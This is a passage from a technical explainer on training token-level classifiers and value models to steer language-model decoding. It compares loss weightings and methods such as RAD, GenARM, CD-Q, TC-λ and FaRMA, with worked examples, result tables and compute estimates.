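Dividing each answer's summed loss by $n_j$, its number of positions, changes what the classifier learns. Suppose half the training answers are concise and 50 tokens long, and half are verbose and 1,000 tokens long. If the loss sums over positions without dividing, a verbose answer counts 20 times as much as a concise one in total, but the two count equally at any position they both reach. If the loss averages over positions, the answers count equally in total, but each position in a concise answer counts 20 times as much as a position in a verbose one.

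At a prefix that both kinds of answer share, the minimiser under averaging is a weighted frequency, in which each answer has weight $1/n_j$. At the first position, before the text gives any clue, the prediction for "concise" is

$$\frac{1/50}{1/50 + 1/1000} = \frac{20}{21} \approx 0.95,$$

although only half the answers are concise. More generally, averaging multiplies the odds of "concise" by 20 wherever the two kinds of answer still share a prefix.

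This makes steering towards concise answers too weak, even though it raises the scores. In the earlier example, the true probability of a concise answer was 0.60 after "because" and 0.20 after "for" or "to". Multiplying the odds by 20 raises these to 0.97 and 0.83. Steering depends on the ratio between candidates' scores, which shrinks from 3 to 1.16. Steering therefore raises the probability of "because" from the base model's 0.50 to 0.54, instead of 0.75.

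Steering towards verbose answers goes wrong in the opposite direction. The true probabilities of a verbose answer, 0.40 and 0.80, differ by a factor of 2, while the biased ones, 0.03 and 0.17, differ by a factor of more than 5. The probability of "for" rises from 0.40 to 0.67, when it should rise to 0.53.

Su and colleagues' set-up could produce this effect because it has equal numbers of concise and verbose answers, an averaged loss, and a single steering strength for all six classes. Raising that strength would improve steering toward "concise" but worsen steering toward "verbose". Averaging the loss can also affect safety classifiers. If refusals run to 40 tokens and harmful answers to 400, it multiplies the odds of "safe" by ten at the start of an answer, when steering can still prevent the harm.

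The remedy is to make the weight on a position independent of the answer's final length, though it may depend on how far into the answer the position lies. All answers that share a prefix then get the same weight at the end of that prefix, so the plain class frequency among them again minimises the loss. The simplest choice is to add up the losses at all positions and divide by one constant for the whole dataset. Training code that averages over all the tokens in a large batch does roughly this. Picking ten random positions from every answer breaks the rule, because any given position is 20 times as likely to be picked in a 50-token answer as in a 1,000-token one.

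*KARL* (2026), a system that answers questions by searching through documents, uses the summed form. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to predict success at every token the agent writes, but not at tokens in the documents it retrieves. The agent's score on a test of hard-to-find facts rose from 59.6 to 70.4 when it used this model to guide its search and pooled 17 parallel searches. A closely related agent improved from 58.5 to 69.5 by pooling 20 attempts without a trained scorer, so the scorer may have contributed little.

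With equal weights on every position, a 1,000-token answer counts 20 times as much as a 50-token one. A small classifier cannot fit every prefix perfectly, so it will fit the later positions of long answers best. Giving position $t$ a weight of $1/t$ would obey the rule and reduce the imbalance, because an answer's total weight would grow only with the logarithm of its length. The 1,000-token answer would then count 1.7 times as much as the 50-token one.

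### Giving late positions more weight

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, moved the weight in the other direction. For a text of $n$ tokens with a true score $\hat r$ between 0 and 1, their loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{n(n+1)/2},$$

where $r_t$ is the prediction after token $t$. The denominator is $1 + 2 + \dots + n$, so the weights add up to 1. In a 50-token text the first position has a weight of 1/1,275 and the last 50/1,275, and the second half of the text has three quarters of the total.

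The stated aim of training on every prefix was to capture both how well the text fits the attribute so far and how well it will fit later. The weights rise through the text, which favours the first aim. Late in a text the label is nearly settled, so the training signal is much less noisy and a small network learns faster from it. However, the classifier is less accurate at the start, where the most choices are still open. In a 100-token text, the first ten positions together get about 1 per cent of the weight.

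The weights also depend on the final length, more steeply than the weights in an average do. The first position in the 50-token answer gets about 390 times the weight of the first position in the 1,000-token answer, compared with 20 times under an average.

| Weight on position $t$ of $n$ | Total weight, 50 tokens | Total weight, 1,000 tokens | First-position prediction for "concise" |
|---|---|---|---|
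| 1 (sum) | 50 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| $1/n$ (average) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| $t$ divided by $n(n+1)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.997 |
| $1/t$ | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.50 |

For a yes/no label, squared error and cross-entropy have the same minimiser, the (weighted) average of the labels, but they penalise errors differently. If the true probability is 0.01 and the classifier predicts 0.001, the excess squared error is 0.00008 and the excess cross-entropy is 0.014. Bayes' rule multiplies by the predicted probability, so a tenfold error in a rare class does real damage, yet squared error barely penalises it. Deng and Raffel steer by adding a multiple of the score to each token's logit, so differences between scores matter rather than ratios, and squared error suits that better.

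Their scorer was GPT-2 Small, trained on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. When it steered GPT-2 Large at one fairly strong setting, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 26 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text lower probability, rose from 11.3 to 13.7. The loss can therefore produce a useful scorer, but the experiment hardly tests long-range prediction, because the continuations had at most 20 tokens and toxicity often shows in a single word.

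### Comparing prefixes in pairs

Preference data often come as a winner and a loser with no class label. Rashid and colleagues carry the finished answers' verdict back to every prefix length $i$ with a separate pairwise loss,

$$L_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x, y^w_{\le i}) - r(x, y^l_{\le i})\big)\right].$$

As with finished answers, only differences between scores matter. If one prefix scores 1.1 more than another, its finished answer should win about 75 per cent of the time, since $\sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$. Adding the same number to every score at length $i$ leaves $L_i$ unchanged, so the loss does not make a score at token 20 comparable with one at token 200. This does not affect the choice of next token, because all the candidates have the same length, but a rule that stops an answer when its score falls below a fixed threshold would be unreliable.

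The published proof that scores behave this way assumes a sufficiently flexible model, but that assumption is not quite enough. Suppose finished answers after prefix A score 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, those after B score 1, 6 or 8, and those after C score 3, 5 or 7, and the higher score always wins. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. A single score per prefix can't reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Predicting a probability for each class avoids the problem, because that probability doesn't depend on which other prefix is in the comparison.

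When the two answers differ in length, Rashid and colleagues pad the shorter one to match. For a 50-token answer paired with a 1,000-token one, 950 of the 1,000 possible comparisons set a finished answer against an unfinished one. If longer answers usually win in the dataset, the model can do well on these comparisons by learning that the finished answer tends to lose.

Their experiments compare this training with ARGS, which scores prefixes with an ordinary reward model, and with Mudgal and colleagues' method, which is trained on final scores, like Yang and Klein's. A separate reward model for finished answers scored 100 outputs from each method. "Best of 10" keeps the highest-scoring of ten complete answers.

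| Task and base model | Prefix pairs | ARGS | Final scores | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT2-large | 2.36 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −0.88 | −0.97 | −1.08 | 0.17 |
| General instructions, Zephyr-7B | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 1.15 |

The advantage over ARGS is clear for summaries, marginal for instructions (p = 0.04) and indistinguishable from chance for dialogue (p = 0.46). Part of the gap for summaries comes from sampling, since ARGS always takes the top-scoring token. The prefix-trained model scored 2.06 when it did the same. For summaries, it had also started from an existing reward model and trained for one more epoch, so the extra training may have contributed to the gap. The low figures for final scores suggest that the final-label approach can underperform, though they come from a competitor's implementation.

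Training on prefixes needn't take much compute. The scorer for summaries and dialogue, DeBERTa, reads text in both directions, so every prefix needs its own pass through the network, and it was trained on only a random sample of prefixes. In the summary task, a sample 1.5 times the size of the original dataset gave a reward of 2.32, compared with 1.64 for a sample the same size as the dataset. Larger samples brought no clear gain.

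### One comparison for a sum of token scores

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, keep a single comparison per pair of finished answers but build the score so that it splits into tokens. Their reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and an answer's score is the log-probability that $\pi_r$ gives it:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training applies the usual pairwise loss to the difference between the winner's sum and the loser's, multiplied by a constant.

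As with any loss on finished answers, the data constrain only each answer's total score, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens must also add up to 1 at every position. The reward model therefore can't put the whole score on the last token, because every earlier token would need a probability of 1, which is impossible once two answers diverge. Xu and colleagues prove that exactly one $\pi_r$ matches any given reward on finished answers, up to a constant for each prompt, so complete data would fix every token's score. Real data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and for the rest the scores depend on the language model that training started from.

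Even with complete data, the token scores would not be values, because $\pi_r$ does not depend on how likely the base model is to write each ending. Suppose token A has two possible endings, with exponentiated rewards of 9 and 1, and token B has two endings with 3 each. Then $\pi_r$ gives A a probability of 10/16, or 0.63. If the base model gives A and B equal probability but writes A's better ending only one time in ten, the average exponentiated reward is 1.8 after A and 3 after B. Reweighting the base model's complete answers by exponentiated reward would choose A with a probability of 0.38. *GenARM* instead multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by those of $\pi_r$, which chooses A with a probability of 0.63. Xu and colleagues prove that, for complete answers, their method can express any distribution an ordinary reward model can reach. The token-by-token rule only approximates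 this reweighting of complete answers.

Under a particular assumption about how people form preferences, a token's score can also be read as an *advantage*, the reinforcement-learning term for how much better an action is than the alternatives at that point. An advantage is enough to choose a token, but it does not estimate how likely the whole answer is to succeed.

*GenARM* still performed well in practice. With 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-4 as judge, it won 65 per cent of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26 per cent. It roughly matched DPO, a standard way of fine-tuning on preferences, winning 48 per cent and losing 45 per cent. When a 7-billion reward model steered a 70-billion base model, it recovered more than 70 per cent of the improvement that DPO achieved at that size. This is one of the few tests on a base model well above 8 billion parameters. The rival steering methods in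 these tests all used reward models trained on finished answers, so the results support token-level scores over ordinary reward models but don't show whether token-level scores beat a classifier trained with the final-label loss.

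## Training each position on the predictions that follow it

The final-label loss gives every position in an answer the same target, even when the text so far gives little evidence about the label. After "The sky looks blue", the right prediction for "concise" is 0.40, but each training answer gives a target of 1 or 0. These targets have a variance of 0.24, so the classifier needs many similar prefixes to average out the noise.

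Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, attribute the noise to uncertainty about how the text will continue and uncertainty about which label the finished text will get. Both are present at early positions, but only the second remains at the last token.

The next token alone gives some information about whether the answer will be concise. The chance of a concise answer is 0.60 after "because" and 0.20 after "for" or "to". If the classifier has learned these two probabilities, they can serve as training targets for the position before. The base model writes "because" half the time, so half the targets are 0.60 and half are 0.20. The targets still average 0.40, but their variance falls from 0.24 to 0.04.

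### The consistency condition

The averages agree because correct predictions satisfy

$$P(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{\le t})\; P(c \mid y_{\le t}, v).$$

As with value, the current prediction equals the weighted average of the predictions one token later. *Learning to classify sequences one token at a time*, a short account by UiPath, the company behind the method, puts this informally: "Your belief today should match what you expect to believe tomorrow." A single token can still move the prediction a long way, as "because" does.

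Consistent predictions can still be wrong. A classifier that outputs 0.5 at every position of every text is perfectly consistent. A loss based on consistency therefore also needs the true label or score at the end of each answer, and training has to carry that information back to earlier positions.

In reinforcement learning this approach is called *temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. Its targets contain the model's own predictions, so training code must treat each target as a fixed number and adjust only the earlier prediction. Otherwise training could also reduce the loss by moving the later, better-informed prediction towards the earlier one. Nikulkov shows that minimising all the squared differences together would put each prediction halfway between the previous prediction and the average next one.

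### CD-Q: the average over all next tokens

Mudgal and colleagues turn the condition directly into a loss, which they call CD-Q:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V(x, y_{\le t}) - v_t\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V(x, y_{\le t}, z).$$

At the token that ends the answer, $v_t$ is the finished answer's score instead. For every other position, the base model supplies a probability for each possible next token $z$, and the scorer supplies its current value for the prefix extended by $z$. The target is the sum of the products. After "The sky looks blue" it is

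$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.40,$$

whichever token the training answer contains next. If the scorer's later values are right, the target has no sampling noise at all.

This is also why CD-Q can learn from text that the base model did not write. If a human answer continues with "for", the target doesn't change, because the base model's probabilities set the weights. But the scorer still has to estimate values for the tokens that the base model is likely to choose, and it learns those values only from texts that resemble what the base model would write. From a collection of formal essays, it would learn little about how the base model's jokes end.

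The sum also requires a value for every token in the vocabulary at every training position. A scorer that rates one prefix per pass would need tens of thousands of passes per position, so the loss is practical only with a head that outputs values for the whole vocabulary in one pass.

Mudgal and colleagues compared CD-Q with the same small scorer trained on final scores. When both predicted the length of finished Reddit replies, the final-score version's predictions were much noisier. Both losses use the exact length as the target at the last token, so noise in that target can't explain the difference. The noisy targets at earlier positions probably disturbed the weights, which all positions share. On 1,500 test pairs of human preferences, CD-Q picked the preferred answer 63.1 per cent of the time and the final-score version 62.9 per cent, a difference of three pairs. Both were less accurate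 on these finished answers than an ordinary reward model, which reached 70.9 per cent.

### TC-λ: the later predictions in the same answer

Maystre and colleagues avoid the sum over the vocabulary. Their loss, TC-λ, takes its targets from the later positions of the training answer itself, where a left-to-right network has already computed predictions. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the target at position $t$ is

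$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,p_{t+k},$$

where $\delta$ is the final label (1 for the answer's own class, 0 for the others), $p_{t+k}$ is the current prediction $k$ tokens later, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the prediction at position $t$.

Take a four-token answer with final label 1, $\lambda = 0.5$, and predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 at the second, third and fourth positions. The target at the first position is

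$$z_1 = 0.5^3 \times 1 + 0.5\,(0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.9) = 0.125 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1125 = 0.5875.$$

If the answer had ended with label 0 after the same predictions, the first target would have been 0.4625. Changing the label therefore changes the first target by only 0.125, compared with 1 under the final-label loss.

In code it is easier to work backwards from the end. The last target is the label, and each earlier one is

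$$z_t = \lambda\, z_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{t+1},$$

which gives 1, 0.95, 0.775 and 0.5875 in the example. Other values of $\lambda$ change the targets as follows.

| Position | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5875 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $\lambda = 1$, the factor $1-\lambda$ is 0, which removes the sum, and $\lambda^{T-t}$ is 1. Every position's target is then the final label, so TC-λ becomes the final-label loss. When $\lambda = 0$, the target for each position before the last is only the next position's prediction.

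The target also sets the size of each correction. With cross-entropy, the gradient on a yes/no classifier's logit is the prediction minus the target. If the classifier predicts 0.3 at the first position, the gradient is −0.29 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and −0.70 under the final-label loss. Both raise the logit.

Unlike CD-Q, TC-λ uses only the token that comes next in the training answer, so the base model's probabilities are reflected only in how often each token appears across many answers. The answers should therefore be sampled from the base model. But the method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, and Maystre and colleagues found that training took almost the same time as with the final-label loss.

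Their code averages the loss over the positions of each text. This weighting exaggerated the odds of "concise" in the previous section. Lowering $\lambda$ does not remove that bias, but the remedy from that section also works for TC-λ.

### FaRMA: the best next token

Rashid and colleagues, who argue that a prefix should get the score of the best answer still reachable from it, need a different target. Their 2025 method, FaRMA, alternates between two losses. One is the usual pairwise loss on finished answers. The other is

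$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[V(x, y_{\le t}) - \max_{v} V(x, y_{\le t}, v)\Big]^2,$$

which they apply to prefixes of the winning answers. Where CD-Q averages over next tokens, FaRMA takes the largest value. In the sky example its target is 0.60, the value after "because", even though the base model writes that token only half the time.

If every position satisfies this constraint exactly, each prefix receives the score of its best completion, because the maximum carries back from the end of the text. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a prefix of the best answer then scores at least as high as any other prefix.

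With limited data, a maximum over a whole vocabulary is a risky target because it selects overestimates. Suppose all 32,000 next tokens have a true value of 0.5 and the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about 0.91. Training then uses this estimate as the target for the previous position, where taking another maximum can increase the error. The effect should be smaller in practice because real errors are not independent. However, most of those tokens never follow that prefix in the data, so training never corrects their values directly. CD-Q is less exposed to this problem because its average gives very little weight to tokens that the base model is unlikely to write.

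### When later predictions save data

The theory behind TC-λ comes from *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023), which uses the example of a shop that tests 100 designs for a web page. Each visitor sees one design at random, a few visitors click through to the checkout, and a few of those buy.

In an invented example, each design has 1,000 visitors, of whom 20 reach the checkout and 2 buy. A direct estimate of a design's sales rate relies on about two purchases, so its standard error is about 70 per cent of the rate. Multiplying the design's own click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout reduces the standard error to about 23 per cent, because the purchase rate can be estimated from all 2,000 people who reached the checkout from any design. This *pooling* is possible because visitors who started on different pages arrive at the same checkout.

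Maystre and colleagues adapt another of these examples to classification. In their version, a sequence passes through a series of layers, each with $W$ states. From any state, it moves to each state in the next layer with equal probability, and after the last layer it ends in class 0 or class 1 with probability one half each. The task is to estimate the probability that a sequence starting in a given first-layer state ends in class 1.

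With $W = 10$ and 200 sequences, about 20 start in that state. The direct estimate, which corresponds to the final-label loss, averages their 20 labels and has a standard error of about 0.11. The indirect estimate, which corresponds to TC-λ with $\lambda = 0$, averages the estimates for the ten states in the second layer. Sequences from every starting state pass through these ten states, so all 200 labels contribute and the standard error is about 0.035. In general, as the number of sequences grows, the squared error of the indirect estimate approaches $1/W$ of the direct estimate's. Simulations with 20 sequences per starting state were consistent with this.

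The benefit can be even larger for differences between states' values, which matter most for steering because steering compares candidate tokens. In a simulation by Cheikhi and Russo with five states per layer and 120 steps, the indirect method cut squared error about fivefold for a single state's value and up to a hundredfold for the difference between two states' values. When two sequences can reach the same state, any error in that state's value affects both estimates equally and cancels out in the difference.

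Text prefixes never meet in this way, because each prefix contains everything written so far. Two prefixes that differ in one token remain different however they continue. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the benefit disappears when a state records this much of its past. In the shop example, this would mean treating "checkout, reached from design 37" as a separate state.

Suppose ten answers begin "The sky looks blue". Five continue with "because", and three of those are concise. The other five continue with "for", and one of those is concise. The direct estimate is 4/10, and the indirect estimate is the same, $\tfrac{5}{10} \times \tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{5}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{4}{10}$. If a model stored a separate number for every prefix, the two losses would give identical predictions.

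Any gain in a real classifier must therefore come from the network treating similar prefixes alike. "The sky looks blue because" and "The sky appears blue because" probably produce similar activations, so the classifier can use answers that began with one to learn what to predict after the other. However, a network trained on final labels also shares its weights across prefixes, so it already does some of this. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't strictly apply to large networks and offer them as intuition, so experiments are needed to tell whether TC-λ helps in practice.

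### Tests on human-written text

Maystre and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on four datasets: medical abstracts (OHSUMED, 23 classes), newsgroup posts (NEWSGROUPS, 20 classes), film reviews (IMDB, 2 classes) and news articles (AG-NEWS, 4 classes). They used held-out texts to choose the settings for each loss and averaged test results over ten training runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the final-label loss before the arrow and TC-λ after it.

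| Dataset | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 30.5 → 33.7 | 65.5 → 68.3 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| NEWSGROUPS | 27.7 → 33.4 | 40.1 → 44.7 | 89.0 → 88.5 |
| IMDB | 63.5 → 64.7 | 74.7 → 75.7 | 94.4 → 94.9 |
| AG-NEWS | 80.0 → 81.4 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 94.8 → 95.0 |

TC-λ was the best method in ten of the twelve cases and second in the other two, both on NEWSGROUPS. On whole posts, the final-label loss beat it by half a point. After 16 tokens, a model trained only on 16-token prefixes beat it, reaching 47.3 per cent. That model had the advantage of learning a single task, but steering with such models would require a separate one for every length.

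The gains are largest after four tokens, where final labels are noisiest, and shrink later in the text, as expected from the argument about noise. Another sign is that TC-λ seemed less prone to overfitting. On OHSUMED and IMDB, its best run made twice as many passes over the training data as the best final-label run.

On OHSUMED, Maystre and colleagues also compared models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A model trained with the final-label loss had to be about ten times larger to match one trained with TC-λ. This ratio comes from a single dataset, on which TC-λ's early gains were well above those on IMDB and AG-NEWS, and they tested no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

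The best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.80 for film reviews to 0.98 for newsgroup posts. The ratio $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ is roughly how many tokens ahead the target extends, which is 4 for $\lambda = 0.80$ and 49 for $\lambda = 0.98$. In a sweep on OHSUMED, $\lambda = 1$ was never the best choice, but the best value depended on how much of the text the classifier had read. Because $\lambda$ was selected by accuracy on whole texts, a classifier meant for steering might need a different value.

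These datasets test only part of what steering requires. A medical abstract has a fixed subject from the start, and the classifier has to recognise it from a few words. To steer towards concise answers, the classifier has to predict how an answer will continue, because its concision depends on text the base model has not yet generated.

### Tests on a model's own solutions

The experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, is closer to steering because its texts were generated by a language model. A model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and Maystre and colleagues labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem and trained a copy of the same model to predict the label at every token.

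After eight tokens, the TC-λ classifier ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one almost 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was clearly better than the final-label classifier while solutions were still short.

The training data contain one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so the classifier learns to start from a score of 0.5 even on a problem that the model solves 31 times in 32. The scores can therefore rank solutions to the same problem, but they are not the model's chances of success.

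To test whether early predictions save tokens, Maystre and colleagues started $2N$ solutions, stopped each after 10 tokens, and finished only the $N$ with the highest scores. The classifier then chose the best finished solution. With $N = 8$ and solutions of 200 tokens, the discarded beginnings add only 80 tokens to the 1,600 in the finished solutions. For the same accuracy, this method used 23 to 33 per cent fewer tokens than sampling $N$ complete solutions and picking the best. The comparison supports early pruning more than it supports TC-λ, because Maystre and colleagues did not report pruning with a final-label classifier. They also used a 0.5-billion model. Current models are far stronger and may produce fewer bad solutions to prune on problems this easy.

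### Longer answers

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final label has a weight of 0.006 in the target for a position 100 tokens before the end, and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for one 1,000 tokens before it. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) consider this decay a serious fault when a model reasons at length before it answers. When they trained a language model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that relies on a value model, and used the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, the language model's answers became shorter and less accurate.

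They first trained the value model on answers from a fixed language model, with $\lambda = 1$, and kept $\lambda = 1$ for its targets afterwards. Together, these two changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0, so the result doesn't show how much $\lambda$ contributed.

Early positions can still learn the outcome despite the label's tiny weight in their target. The rest of the target consists of later predictions, so early positions can learn from those once they reflect the label. But with a lookahead of about 20 tokens, information from the end of a 10,000-token answer needs roughly 500 steps to reach the beginning, and an error at any step travels back with it. Sharing model weights between positions may reduce the number of steps, though by how much is uncertain.

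Later work on reasoning models has kept to final outcomes. *VAPO* (2025) recommends $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets, and Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, use it in all their experiments, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They warn that lower values introduce bias because the targets then depend on predictions that may be wrong, while final outcomes are noisy but right on average. However, their reinforcement learning setting favours final outcomes, because it produces new answers throughout training, which averages out noise, and keeps changing the language model, which makes old predictions unreliable. A prefix classifier often has only a limited set of rollouts, from a base model that does not change.

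For a long answer, one compromise is to choose $\lambda$ based on the answer's length. For example, $\lambda$ has to be about 0.998 for the final label to have a weight of 0.1 at the first of 1,000 tokens.

### Combining final scores and next predictions

Nikulkov ran the only independent test of TC-λ covered here, using reward models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters trained on preference pairs. The test compared TC-λ with Nikulkov's own method, which adds two terms to the usual pairwise loss. One term trains each position's score towards the score of the finished answer, and the other trains it towards the score at the next position.

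On finished answers, the two methods were within about a point of each other. Given only the first half of each answer, TC-λ picked the preferred one 53 to 86 per cent of the time, and the combined loss did better at every size, by 2 to 14 points. Part of this gap may come from $\lambda$, which was 0.95 throughout. Answers could run to 1,024 tokens, so halfway through a long one the final score had almost no weight. The adapted TC-λ also used squared error on scores, whereas the original uses cross-entropy on class probabilities.

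An experiment with each term alone, on an 8-billion-parameter model, is more informative about the targets themselves. Too much weight on either term lowers accuracy on finished answers, so a fair comparison uses weights that make this accuracy equal for the two terms.

| Terms added to the pairwise loss | Accuracy, finished answers | Accuracy, first halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 53.4% |
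| Next prediction, moderate weight | 92.3% | 67.1% |
| Next prediction, high weight | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Final score | 92.7% | 77.9% |
| Both | 92.5% | 84.7% |

Training on final scores alone raised accuracy on the first halves of answers by 24 points without reducing accuracy on finished answers. Training on next predictions alone could match that gain only by losing about a point of accuracy on finished answers. Training on both worked best, which suggests that the next-prediction term is more useful as an addition to final scores than as a replacement.

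Even with the combined loss, the predictions do not match the true average of the final score. In Nikulkov's checks, answers that scored high midway tended to finish even higher, and those that scored low tended to finish even lower. The midway predictions were therefore not extreme enough, and a classifier with this fault would steer too weakly.

### FaRMA's results

Rashid and colleagues tested FaRMA with a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries and a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue. A separate reward model scored 100 summaries and 50 dialogue answers per method. The table shows the average score with its standard error, and the total time in minutes.

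| Method | Summaries | Time | Dialogue | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 |
| Final scores | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 |
| Prefix pairs | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 |

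FaRMA clearly beat the scorer trained on final scores in both summarization and dialogue. Its lead over the scorer trained on prefix pairs was about two standard errors for summaries, but could easily be due to chance for dialogue. CARDS, which checks the text against a reward threshold without scoring every token, scored slightly higher than FaRMA on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions, FaRMA scored −1.20 and ARGS −1.35, but with 50 samples and standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3, this is weak evidence that FaRMA is better.

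FaRMA is fast because its head scores the whole vocabulary at once. It made about 107 model calls per summary, compared with 640 to 660 for the methods that score candidates one by one. Halving the size of the reward model reduced the dialogue time from 5 minutes to 3 but lowered the score from 1.80 to 1.41.

Steering towards the best next token did not make the answers more alike. Ten FaRMA answers to the same dialogue prompt overlapped less than ten from the base model alone, and for summaries the overlap was about the same. But a higher reward did not guarantee accuracy. In one published example, a woman complains that she always has to suggest plans to her boyfriend, and FaRMA's summary describes him as the one more likely to suggest them. Several other methods made similar mistakes on that post.

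These results don't isolate the effect of taking the maximum, because FaRMA differs from its rivals in its loss, output layer and training data all at once. The decisive test would be to train the same network on the same data with an average in place of the maximum, but Rashid and colleagues do not report one.

### Choosing a loss

The final-label loss is the best starting point when rollouts are plentiful or answers are thousands of tokens long. Its targets are correct on average, and only the position weights need tuning.

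TC-λ is worth trying when rollouts are scarce and answers are at most a few hundred tokens long. Since $\lambda = 1$ gives the final-label loss, one sweep over $\lambda$ compares the two. The sweep should measure cross-entropy on held-out rollouts at the positions where steering will happen, because choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy on finished answers can give the wrong value. For preference pairs, there is better evidence for adding a small next-prediction term to a final-score term.

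CD-Q suits a project that has scored text from other sources but few rollouts, if the base model's next-token probabilities are available and the scorer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. There is less evidence for CD-Q than for TC-λ. Mudgal and colleagues prove convergence only for training on final scores, though they point to a modified version of CD-Q that does converge.

FaRMA's maximum suits systems that search widely. CD-Q's average, used with the same vocabulary-wide network, is better suited to steering that produces a single answer.

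## Scoring all possible next tokens fast enough

Steering compares possible next tokens, so the classifier has to make a prediction for each one. For a 300-token answer and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that means 9.6 million predictions. Considering only the base model's 20 most probable tokens at each step reduces the number to 6,000. A *vocabulary-wide head*, an output layer that scores every possible next token at once, needs 300 passes through the classifier. A guardrail such as *PGuard* (2026), which flags unsafe answers as they appear, avoids the problem because it only scores text that already exists.

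### Reusing stored computation

The obvious way to score a candidate is to add it to the prefix and run the classifier over the whole text again. With 20 candidates at each of 300 positions, the classifier would process about 900,000 tokens, not counting the prompt.

Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding (RAD) reduces this to 6,000. Its scorer is a left-to-right transformer, so the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Adding a token leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so RAD stores them and computes only those of the new candidate. For $k$ candidates at each of $m$ steps, the work grows with $km$ instead of $km^2$. A model that reads in both directions can't reuse stored activations this way, because a new token changes the activations at every position.

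Deng and Raffel replaced the output layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with one that gives a single score, so each candidate token needs its own short pass through the network. They estimate that a pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network), which comes to 3.4 billion operations for twenty candidates. By comparison, generating one token takes 1.4 billion operations with GPT-2 Large and 129 billion with LLaMA 65B.

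The table shows the total arithmetic per generated token as a multiple of the base model's. The 3.4 and 1.03 are Deng and Raffel's estimates, and the other figures follow from the sizes of the models.

| Scorer | Base model | 20 candidates, one pass each | One pass for all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | 3.4 | 1.12 |
| GPT-2 Small | LLaMA 7B | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| GPT-2 Small | LLaMA 65B | 1.03 | 1.001 |
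| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | LLaMA-2 7B | 4.1 | 1.16 |

When the scorer is tiny and the base model is very large, 20 passes through the scorer add relatively little computation. Scoring the candidates in a single pass matters more when the scorer is a sizeable fraction of the base model's size. Scoring all 32,000 candidates separately is impractical even with GPT-2 Small as the scorer, because it would take about 42 times as much arithmetic as running LLaMA 65B.

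RAD's memory use also grows in proportion to $k$, because it copies the stored activations for every candidate. For GPT-2 Small with 16-bit numbers, 20 copies of a 300-token prefix take about 220 megabytes per answer. The copies can be avoided because all the candidates share the same prefix. In the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) modified LLaMA's code so that the candidates share one copy of the prefix's activations and each adds only its own.

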